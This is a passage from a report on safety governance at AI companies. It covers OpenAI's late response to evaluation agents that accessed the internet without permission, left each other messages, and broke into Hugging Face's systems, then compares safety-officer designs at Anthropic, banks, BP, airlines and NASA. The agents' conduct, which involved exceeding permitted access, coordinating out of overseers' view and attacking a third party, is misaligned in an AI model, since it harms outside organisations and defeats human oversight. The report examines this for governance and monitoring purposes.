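| 7 July | The leaders of the response still did not know about the message board or its importance | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
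| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked its systems | OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own models |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI's investigators to the agents and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI stopped the runs 22 days after the June alert and more than seven weeks after the first signs in May. The agents attacked Hugging Face in between.

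The people who decided on 27 June and 7 July apparently lacked information that colleagues already had. A strange burst of network traffic could be a minor technical fault, but it looks much worse to someone who knows agents have been leaving each other messages for weeks.

The warning may also have seemed less serious because similar incidents were familiar. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Staff who see many small oddities come to nothing can easily assume the next one is harmless too.

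The Safety Advisory Group was poorly placed to help because its work usually begins when staff send it test results, and here the danger arose while staff were still running the tests. The fast track would have been available only if somebody had recognised a severe risk and asked for it.

Most of what the public knows about the early decisions comes from OpenAI. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to investigate. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their assignment covered only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the May observations and the decision of 27 June. OpenAI's documents also differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. In its technical report, as Axios quotes it, OpenAI concedes that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its summary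 from the same day uses "should have".

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. Automated alerts now go to researchers as well as security engineers. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

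Under the 30-minute rule, on-call staff would need a good reason to let an evaluation continue after a severe alert, so if they were unsure, they would pause it. On 27 June, they let the evaluation continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. The new rule will interrupt some harmless work, but pausing an evaluation is far less disruptive than delaying a launch, because no customer is waiting for the evaluation.

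### The Superalignment team and later reorganisations

OpenAI had earlier tried to give a safety team resources of its own. In July 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and safety researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years.

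Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their Superalignment team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

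The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. The team could not enforce its share and had to ask for chips from the same managers who supplied everyone else, so it lacked financial independence despite having a very large budget on paper.

In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very advanced AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left the company that month. OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) listed a Preparedness team for catastrophic risks, research teams for safety and alignment, and platform safety teams that enforced the rules for users. In December 2025, the company advertised for a head of preparedness in its Safety Systems organisation, according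 to SiliconANGLE (2025).

Not For Private Gain reports that the head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. The disputed reorganisation of the Preparedness team took place at the end of July. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost their job, but argued that no single team now had a complete overview, because different people were responsible for biology and for cybersecurity.

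One advantage of dividing the work by subject is that a biologist who works alongside the researchers training a model may spot a problem sooner than a central team would. But risks that cross subjects may be missed. If a model could use its hacking skills to get at dangerous biological data, for example, the biology and security specialists may each assume that the other is dealing with it.

Frequent reorganisation makes it harder for safety staff to build authority, whatever the merits of each change. An evaluator needs to know whom to warn, and that person needs to know how seriously to take the evaluator. They have to work this out again when the team moves or its head leaves.

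### Closeness to the work and dependence on managers

The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for keeping safety staff close to the work. OpenAI's timeline puts the agents' first forbidden internet access on 26 May, and a team inside the company noticed such access before the end of May. An outside assessor who visited once a quarter would probably have missed it.

People inside the company can also fix problems early, when it is easier. If evaluators find signs of deception halfway through training, they can work with the engineers on the next stage. If they find the same signs a week before launch, the company has little choice but to release the model anyway or shelve it, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

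Dependence on management does the most harm when safety work competes for something executives also want. Before agents in OpenAI's evaluations broke into Hugging Face, the company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

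Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed. OpenAI now requires it for all training and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. Whatever OpenAI's reason for leaving it off before, monitoring that needs this much computing power competes directly with research and products. A safety team that has to ask a research executive for computing power is in a weak position to insist on it, as the Superalignment team found.

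A company can correct some of these weaknesses without moving its safety staff. It can let on-call staff pause an internal run and require someone outside the project to approve the restart. It can reserve computing power for monitoring in the annual budget, so nobody has to request it during a busy month. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes alignment tests and close monitoring for models its own staff use. These measures should help if the company keeps paying for them.

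Management's control over appointments is harder to fix. The chief executive could ask the board to approve the advisory group's members, or give the group's chair a fixed term that management cannot cut short. Either change would make it easier for the group to give unwelcome advice, but the group still couldn't hold a release.

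## A safety chief who reports to the chief executive

A company can take its head of safety out of the research organisation and have that person report directly to the chief executive. The safety chief then has the same rank as the heads of research and product. Those two executives can't cut the safety budget or decide which evaluators get promoted, but the chief executive still can.

### Arguments for and against direct reporting

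Suppose evaluators discover on a Monday that a model due for release on Thursday can help an intruder shut down a hospital's computers. The safety chief can tell the chief executive that afternoon. If the chief executive agrees that the problem is serious, the launch stops the same day and product engineers start fixing the model. A board of part-time directors could also stop the launch, but it would take longer to assemble and couldn't easily reassign engineers or computing power.

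Rank also helps well before launch week. A safety chief who attends the meetings where executives plan the year can point out in April, while the date is still easy to move, that an October launch leaves only nine days for testing. A researcher three levels down might not hear about the schedule until September.

The main weakness is that the chief executive settles every dispute between the safety chief and the head of product, which moves the conflict of interest up a level without removing it. The chief executive can overrule the safety chief privately, without the board ever hearing about it, or replace the safety chief with someone more accommodating. A safety chief who expects to need the chief executive's support soon may also give way on a problem that looks worrying but not severe.

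Supporters of this arrangement can reply that a chief executive who doesn't care about safety will find a way around almost any internal structure, and that a safety chief kept at a distance would hear about decisions too late. This is a good reason to give the safety chief daily access to the chief executive, but a much weaker one for letting the chief executive alone decide whether the safety chief keeps the job. A company can provide that access and still limit the chief executive's power to dismiss, for example by having the safety chief also report to the board, as many banks do with their chief risk officers.

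### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the best-documented post of this kind at an AI company. In the first version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised to appoint one, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 of the framework took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer is responsible for putting the policy into practice. This includes:

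- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy
- making sure that the work has enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken the policy
- deciding what the policy means where it is unclear, and proposing changes to it.

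Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, according to AI Productivity. NeuronFeed's *Jared Kaplan* dates the change to October 2024.

Anthropic's arrangement differs from the textbook design because its chief science officer, Kaplan, is involved in research. Kaplan knows how the models work and is hard to mislead with a flattering test result, but may also have to judge the risks of research he helped to plan.

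Being a co-founder gives Kaplan some protection. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters once Anthropic goes public. A chief executive would find it awkward to sideline one of them. An officer hired from outside would start without that protection. Anthropic does not specify in the policy whom the officer reports to, or who can set their pay or dismiss them.

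### Decisions that need two people

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its measures against them. Its own experts write a draft, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead.

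The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors, have a larger role in some decisions than in others.

| Matter | Who decides in management | Role of the board and the trust |
|---|---|---|
| A normal Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | The chief executive and the officer together | Both receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism promptly after approval |
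| A Risk Report that relies heavily on the dangers other companies' models already pose | The chief executive and the officer together | Both must approve the report |
| A change to the policy | The chief executive and the officer propose it | The board approves it in consultation with the trust |
| The meaning of an unclear passage | The officer | None specified |

The second row covers what Anthropic calls marginal risk. A company might argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little danger because competitors already sell similar ones. Executives under commercial pressure could find that argument convenient, so it makes sense to require approval from people outside management. But someone must first decide whether the argument plays a "major role" in the report, and that is probably the officer, since the officer interprets the policy.

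If the chief executive and the officer both have to approve a release, either should be able to hold it by refusing. However, Anthropic's policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. The officer's approval is a real requirement if the release has to wait until both agree, but it is closer to advice if the chief executive can decide alone or appoint another officer. Anthropic could add a sentence to the policy saying what happens when the two disagree.

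Joint approval also applies to the Risk Reports, which don't accompany every new model. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The officer's general duty to approve relevant decisions would cover such a release, but the policy doesn't set out the same joint approval procedure for it.

The officer's position also depends on what the policy requires. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. An officer who wanted to stop a model could point to a missing safeguard. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because it feared that a careful company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. It now commits to delay in a few situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors,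 and otherwise weighs a model's risks against its benefits. An officer who objects now often has to win an argument about how large the benefits are, and the chief executive may be at least as confident about those as the officer is.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The pause shows that a chief executive can stop releases, but it is much weaker evidence of what a safety chief could do alone, because the safety chief's power matters most when the chief executive wants to go ahead.

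Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to follow its mission. If that is right, the company's safety chief has worked with an unusually sympathetic chief executive. A reporting line that depends on that sympathy could fail when the chief executive leaves.

### Reports of non-compliance

Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of the policy by name or anonymously. They can choose between the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Since early 2026, Anthropic has also let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations, which should help people who have noticed something odd but aren't ready to accuse anyone.

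Anthropic promises to investigate complaints promptly, record what it finds and protect the people who complained from retaliation. Every quarter the board receives an update on all complaints, including those that turned out to be wrong. If an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

These rules would help the engineer whose research lead threatens to fire anyone who objects to a release. The engineer can bypass the research lead, and the officer can't hide the complaint, because the board will see it in the next quarterly update. But that update could arrive after the launch. The rules also concern breaches of the policy, so they give less help to an engineer who thinks the executives followed it and still made a reckless decision.

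In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found several lapses, including a set of evaluations finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well have been sensible, since hurried tests can miss more than late ones. But it is uncomfortable that the person who helps to run a policy can also judge how serious a lapse was and propose a change so that it would no longer count as one. The board has to approve such a change, so it should ask for a second opinion on the lapse.

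### Approving decisions and challenging them

In the three lines model, the people who run an activity are responsible for managing its risks, and someone else challenges how they do it. Anthropic's safety officer does some of both, overseeing the safeguards, approving decisions that rely on them and hearing complaints that the safeguards fell short.

The officer might approve a model in January after tests on well-known toxins, and a biologist might complain in March that the tests were too narrow. The officer would then have to decide whether the company broke its policy. The answer would depend on what the policy means by an adequate assessment, and the officer decides that too. Even an honest person would find it hard to be neutral about a decision they had signed two months earlier. The biologist could complain to another executive instead, but might not think of a disagreement over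 test design as a complaint about anyone's conduct.

If someone else approved releases, executives could ignore the safety officer's objections. It therefore seems reasonable for the officer to both challenge and approve a release, provided that the officer did not build the safeguards under review. In an American drug factory, the quality control unit similarly reviews and approves medicine that other people make.

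Anthropic has some protection against an officer who becomes too attached to earlier decisions. The board and the trust see the internal criticism as well as the finished report, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it made good decisions.

The company could go further by asking a different senior scientist to write the case against release for each Risk Report. This would take the scientist perhaps a week or two. It would give the officer a specific objection to answer, whereas a general request for comments may bring in many small corrections and no serious objection.

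### Comparable posts at other AI companies

Stelling and colleagues compared twelve developers' safety frameworks in late 2025 and found that only Anthropic described an executive post of this kind in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned related roles. They caution that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. Another developer might therefore have a powerful safety chief whom its framework doesn't mention.

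OpenAI's closest equivalent in 2026 is its head of safety, Saachi Jain, but the company's release procedure doesn't require Jain's signature. G42's chief responsible AI officer sits on a committee, and Google DeepMind relies on councils.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would legally require every large developer to name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for following its safety framework. Regulators and staff would then know whom to ask. But the proposal doesn't require that officer to be independent of research or able to refuse a release, so a company could comply by naming its head of product.

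### BP after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. BP, which owned most of the well, already had a group head of safety and operations, Mark Bly, but not every project had safety specialists with enough authority. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who studied the accident, criticised BP for having its engineers report to managers who also had to meet cost and speed targets.

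That September, BP announced a new Safety and Operational Risk function. Bly led it and reported directly to the incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley. The function set common standards, audited the businesses against them and placed specialists in operating units such as drilling projects and refineries. The specialists worked beside local managers but answered to the safety function. They could intervene if they thought an operation was unsafe, and could take a dispute up their own chain of managers as far as Bly.

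Where the safety staff worked may have mattered more than Bly's new reporting line. A safety chief at headquarters can only act on problems that somebody reports. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's early warnings did not reach the leaders of the response in time. A safety specialist in the evaluation team, with a manager outside it, would have had an obvious person to tell. An AI company could assign such specialists to each large training run and product team.

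Because the specialists work next to the same people every day, they may start to share those colleagues' priorities. Moving them between projects every year or two would help, although the company would lose some of their detailed knowledge with each move.

BP's safety record improved after the disaster, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the safety function. By its own count, BP's most serious leaks and similar process accidents fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. Over the same period, it changed how it managed drilling and sold many of its businesses to pay for the spill, including two large American refineries. An outside expert also checked for BP's board whether the company had carried out the 26 recommendations from its investigation of the disaster. Such a review can show that a company has changed its procedures, but not that the new procedures prevent accidents.

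BP had further serious accidents, including a fire in September 2022 that killed two workers at its refinery in Toledo, Ohio. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found, among other problems, that the refinery had not learned enough from earlier incidents. BP had reorganised by then, so the fire is imperfect evidence of how well the 2010 design worked. But it suggests that a safety function still needs attention and money long after the disaster that prompted it.

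### The accountable executive in aviation

US aviation regulators require each airline to name an accountable executive, often the chief executive, who has final authority over its operations and controls the money and staff they need. The accountable executive signs the airline's safety policy, regularly reviews its safety performance and must act if that performance is poor. They can delegate much of the work but keep ultimate responsibility. The executive can't easily blame an accident on an understaffed safety department, because they decided how many people it had.

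Other managers run the safety system on the accountable executive's behalf and report regularly on how well it works. European Union rules for aircraft maintenance companies require the people in charge of safety management to have direct access to the accountable manager, the European name for the accountable executive. This lets them raise a problem without first convincing the head of maintenance, whose schedule might suffer.

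An airline's safety manager mostly advises and monitors, while the accountable executive decides. Anthropic instead divides the responsibility between two executives who must both approve, so after an accident each could say they had relied on the other. But Anthropic's safety officer appears to have more formal power over a decision than an airline's safety manager has.

Airlines use joint approval for individual flights. Before an American passenger airline's scheduled flight departs, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground must both sign its release, and they may sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely. If either refuses, the flight waits. Anthropic could apply the same rule when its chief executive and its safety officer disagree. The comparison is imperfect, because captains and dispatchers can work from weather reports and fuel tables, and neither can fire the other.

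Formal access doesn't guarantee that bad news reaches the top. Boeing created the post of chief aerospace safety officer in 2021. Three years later, an expert panel assembled by the Federal Aviation Administration still found that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees saw the company's safety culture differently.

A large American passenger airline must have a director of safety, and must tell the Federal Aviation Administration within ten days if that person leaves or the post falls vacant. The chief executive can still dismiss a director who causes trouble, but an inspector may soon ask why. An AI company could easily copy this by promising to tell its board, and any regulator that supervises it, within a few days of a change of safety chief. The departing safety chief should be able to send them a separate account of what happened.

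## A risk chief who also reports to the board

Large American banks must have their chief risk officer report to both the chief executive and a committee of the board. The chief executive works with the risk officer every day and can act on a warning at once. The directors don't have to depend on the chief executive to find out what the risk officer thinks.

### The American rule

The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) apply to bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $100 billion in assets. Each must appoint a chief risk officer with experience of managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The officer oversees the limits on how much risk the whole company may take and monitors whether the business stays within them. The officer reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

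The risk committee's only job is to oversee risk management. It meets at least once a quarter, reviews the officer's regular reports and keeps full records of its decisions. Its chair can't have worked for the company in the previous three years, or be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time. At least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large financial firm, and so should be able to follow a technical argument.

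The officer has to report to the committee every quarter on emerging risks and weaknesses in the company's risk management. This duty helps the officer in an argument with the chief executive, because going to the directors uninvited may look disloyal.

The company must also ensure that the officer's pay is "consistent with providing an objective assessment" of its risks. A bonus tied to sales of a product under review would be hard to defend. However, the rule does not specify who sets the pay or who can dismiss the officer. A chief executive who controlled both could allow the quarterly reports and still make clear to the officer what they should contain.

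### The Basel guidelines

The Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from the main financial centres, gives more detailed advice on pay and dismissal. Its guidelines aren't law, and each country decides how to apply them. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026) recommends that:

- the board or its risk committee approves the risk officer's appointment and dismissal
- the same directors review the officer's performance and approve the officer's pay and budget
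- the officer has unrestricted access to the directors and can meet them without executives present
- the bank announces publicly if it removes the officer, and discusses its reasons with its supervisor
- the officer holds no other executive post and runs no part of the business that earns revenue.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, would not meet the last of these conditions, because he is also the company's chief science officer. The Basel Committee accepts a double role if the two jobs are compatible and the bank can't avoid combining them, for example because it is small. Anthropic is not small, but it may have few people who understand its models as well as Kaplan does.

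The Basel Committee also discusses the conflict that Anthropic's officer could face over earlier approvals. At some banks, the risk officer sits on the committee that approves large loans and may later have to criticise a loan it approved. Some banks have found it better to let the officer veto loans but not approve them.

An AI company could do the same by making the head of research responsible for approving a release and letting the risk chief block it. The risk chief would then find it somewhat easier to criticise the model later, but the company would lose the protection of requiring the risk chief's signature before a release.

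### A dispute that reached the directors

MF Global was an American brokerage run by Jon Corzine. In 2010 its chief risk officer became worried about Corzine's growing bets on the bonds of indebted European governments. The officer objected to Corzine about the bets, then showed the directors what could happen if markets turned against the firm. The directors still let the bets grow. The risk officer left in early 2011, and MF Global went bankrupt that October.

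The directors heard the risk officer's warning because the officer had access to the board, but they sided with Corzine. If the officer had lacked that access, Corzine could have kept the warning from them. The table compares what a chief executive in such a dispute can do under each arrangement, assuming that a company with two reporting lines also follows the Basel guidelines.

| What the chief executive might try | If the risk chief reports only to the chief executive | If the risk chief also reports to the board |
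|---|---|---|
| Keep a warning from the directors | Easy, unless someone leaks it | Difficult, because the risk chief can meet the directors alone |
| Dismiss the risk chief | The chief executive decides | The directors must approve, and the company announces it |
| Cut the risk chief's bonus or budget | The chief executive decides | The directors must approve |
| Go ahead despite the objection | Possible | Possible, unless the directors step in |

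As the last row shows, a second reporting line doesn't by itself stop a launch. If an AI company plans to launch a model on Thursday and its risk committee next meets in six weeks, the chief executive can launch the model and explain the decision to the committee afterwards. The risk chief could phone the committee's chair right away, but the chair would need some power to delay the launch.

The arrangement adds very little delay to safe releases, since the risk chief goes to the directors only with regular reports and serious disputes. But the chief executive may become guarded with a colleague who also reports to the board, and may stop sharing half-formed plans. The risk chief would then lose some of the early information that makes daily access to the chief executive valuable.

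### Bank performance and the risk officer's reporting line

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, used the crisis of 2007–2008 to compare reporting lines. They recorded how American banks had organised their risk management in 2006, then measured the return on each bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008. They had data on reporting lines for 85 banks, mostly large ones, whose shares lost an average of 26% over that period.

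The researchers used banks where no risk officer reported to the chief executive or directly to the board as the baseline, and adjusted for differences such as size, capital and earlier returns. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did about 24 percentage points better than the baseline, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. If a baseline bank lost 26%, a similar bank would have lost about 2% with the risk officer reporting to the board and about 54% with the risk officer reporting to the chief executive. Profits followed the same pattern.

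These effects are very large, but they come from very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks in either group could have changed the result a lot. The pattern held when the researchers changed the period, the measure of returns and the other factors they adjusted for, but none of those checks added banks. The researchers also acknowledge that some other characteristic could have affected both a bank's reporting lines and its losses.

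The study doesn't test the American rule directly, because it estimates the effect of each reporting line separately, not the effect of having both. Aebi and colleagues recommend putting the risk officer on the same level as the chief executive, ideally with both reporting to the board. They warn that this may reduce a bank's performance in normal times.

In their main estimate, having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower during the crisis, and each meeting the committee held per year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. A committee therefore had to meet about seven times a year before its bank did better than a bank without one. The average committee met four times, which is also the legal minimum for large American banks today. The sample is small, so the exact figure deserves little trust, but it makes sense that directors who rarely meet would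 be of little use to a worried risk officer.

### The risk officer's status

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied status and expertise. They followed 72 listed bank holding companies, which together held 78% of American banking assets in 2007, and gave each one a score for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combined six facts:

1. whether the company had a chief risk officer
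2. whether that person was an executive officer
3. whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
4. how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
5. whether an independent director on the committee responsible for risk had worked in finance
6. whether that committee met more often than average.

The researchers tested whether companies with higher scores had fewer extreme losses. Their main measure was a company's average share price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% across the whole sample. Companies with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had smaller falls on this measure in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns.

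Ellul and Yerramilli similarly found that, from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with smaller extreme losses in the next, including when they compared each company with itself in other years. In years without a crisis, the score was not associated with share returns, so strong risk management did not obviously cost shareholders money in those years.

This larger study is evidence for giving a risk chief high rank and good pay, and for putting directors with relevant experience on the committee that hears the reports. Its score doesn't include the risk chief's reporting line, so it can't confirm what Aebi and colleagues found.

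### Whether safer banks choose stronger risk officers

A bank may appoint a powerful risk officer because it is already cautious, and it would then do well in a crisis even if the officer achieved nothing. But a bank that plans to take large risks may also appoint a powerful officer to manage them, which would make such officers look less useful than they are.

To find out which was more common, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how banks changed after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. If banks matched their risk management to the risks they took, those with the worst losses should have strengthened it most. Instead, those banks had lower scores than others over the following decade and improved no faster. This suggests that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk and keep their risk officers weak, so at least part of the association probably comes from the banks' existing attitudes.

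The researchers used statistical methods to try to separate the effect of the risk officer from changes in a bank's attitude to risk. One method predicted changes in a bank's score from changes in the scores of similar banks. The association remained, and they concluded that changing attitudes could not explain all of it. But similar banks react to the same crises and the same pressure from supervisors, so the result doesn't settle the question, and Ellul and Yerramilli describe the two explanations as very hard to tell apart.

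### Banks that the law forced to appoint a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a better test. It required listed banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee. Some banks therefore appointed a risk officer because of the law rather than because they were already cautious.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but it fell no more at the banks that had to add a risk officer or committee than at the others. There was weak evidence that adding a risk officer increased risk.

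The team later extended its data to 2018 and summarised the results in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). The team ran 120 versions of the analysis, using five measures of risk. The new committee or officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them and significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no clear effect. Many versions use the same banks, so they amount to far fewer than 120 separate experiments. The team also couldn't use one of its two methods on risk officers, because too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold.

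This result seems to contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's, perhaps because the studies measured different things. Balasubramanyan and colleagues recorded only whether a bank had a risk officer. They could not tell from public documents whether the officer reported to both the chief executive and the committee, or had the right experience. A bank could have met the legal requirement by appointing a junior risk officer whom the traders ignored, but it would have scored lower on Ellul and Yerramilli's measure. Both results would make sense if risk officers reduce risk only when they have power within the bank.

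A less encouraging explanation is that risk officers are powerful only at banks that already want to be careful. If so, an AI company with a reckless chief executive would gain little from creating the post, even with well-written rules.

Hiring a risk chief could even lead a company to take more risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances. Research leads at an AI company might similarly test their own models less carefully if they expect the risk chief to catch mistakes.

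### Failures at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, and its investment office in London had its own risk officer. That year the bank lost about $6 billion on the London office's trades. According to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, testified that the office had misinformed senior management.

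A direct line to the board is of little use if the risk chief doesn't know what is happening lower in the company. Safety specialists in each unit, like those BP introduced after Deepwater Horizon, would keep the risk chief better informed than more meetings with directors would.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates had cut the value of its long-term bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Its chief risk officer had left in April 2022, and the bank did not fill the post for about eight months, while interest rates rose quickly.

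In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve describes a decision from April 2022 that a risk officer should have challenged. The bank had broken one of its limits on interest-rate risk. It responded by assuming that depositors would leave their money in for longer, which reduced the measured risk but not the actual risk.

The vacancy probably wasn't the main cause of the failure, because the bank had bought most of the bonds while it still had a risk officer. Wishnick writes in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* that the bank's risk committee tolerated breaches of important internal controls and approved transactions that increased the bank's exposure to rising rates. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

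Dual reporting relies heavily on one person, so when the post is vacant, the chief executive and the directors both lose the same source of warnings. The American rule requires a bank to appoint a risk officer but sets no deadline for replacing one. An AI company could name in advance a deputy with the same access to directors, and require the board to approve any high-risk release while the post is vacant.

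### What an AI developer could copy

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes that AI developers adopt risk management practices from older industries, including a chief risk officer. It also proposes that each developer decide in advance how much risk it will tolerate, preferably expressed as the probability of a given amount of harm. The developer would then translate that figure into test results that show how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards must work.

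Limits of this kind would make the risk chief's reports much more useful to directors. Few directors can judge whether a model's answers about virology are alarming, but any of them can ask why a model scored 70 on a test when the limit was 50. The risk chief would still have to explain how the company chose the limit and tell the directors whenever someone proposed to change it. Directors should question changes like Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption about its depositors.

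The Basel rules on appointment, dismissal, pay and budget would work at an AI company with few changes. They would give its safety staff managerial independence and some financial independence, which the safety groups inside management lack. The board would need to take extra care over pay, because senior staff at AI companies often own shares that may be worth far more than their salaries. A risk chief with many shares could gain more from a successful launch than the board could offer for an honest report. The board could pay the risk chief mostly in cash, or make them wait several years before selling shares.

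A bank's way of measuring risk is much harder to transfer to an AI company. A bank sees thousands of loans succeed or fail every year and can check its forecasts against them. The severe harms that AI safety frameworks cover are so rare that a developer may have no earlier cases to learn from. An AI company's chief executive can therefore dismiss a risk chief's estimate as speculation more easily than a bank's chief executive can dismiss a record of unpaid loans. If a released model causes no disaster, nobody will know whether the estimate was too high or the company was lucky.

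Another difficulty is that directors may put shareholders' interests ahead of the public's. Wishnick argues that bank shareholders want more risk than is good for the public, because the public pays for the worst losses, and that the Federal Reserve has done little to make risk committees put the public first. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis and, in some estimates, did worse. They suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that seemed good for shareholders at the time. An AI accident could harm people who have no connection with the company, so its directors might understand the risk chief's warning and still decide to launch.

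Banks also face supervisors, some of whom work inside the largest banks. A bank that removes its risk officer can expect supervisors to ask why, and they can restrict its business or, in the worst case, take away its licence. This gives directors a strong reason to listen to the risk officer, even when the chief executive is persuasive. AI developers don't need a comparable licence. An AI company could promise to announce the dismissal of its risk chief and publish the reasons, but no supervisor could close it down for breaking that promise.

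## A separate technical authority with its own budget

A technical authority is a body outside the project that controls the safety requirements. If the project can't meet one of them, it must ask the authority for a waiver, which is written permission to proceed anyway. This means the people who want to launch have to persuade the authority, whereas a risk chief who thinks a launch is too dangerous has to persuade the chief executive or the directors to stop it.

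Suppose an AI company requires its evaluators to test every new model in a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, but a research lead who is short of time wants to test only the finished product. If the company has a technical authority, the extra test stays compulsory until the authority agrees to drop it, so the research lead can't skip it and explain the decision later.

### Challenger and the silent safety programme

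NASA adopted this design after three fatal accidents. In January 1967, a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test of Apollo 1. Congress then made NASA create separate safety offices, but NASA tied their funding to the programmes they were supposed to oversee.

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-ring seals in a booster rocket joint. After many hours of testimony, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. The night before the launch, NASA's Marshall centre held a teleconference with Thiokol, which made the boosters, and nobody thought to invite a safety engineer. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

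The commission called this "the silent safety program". At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle's hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for flight. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency but had a staff of only 20. One staff member spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

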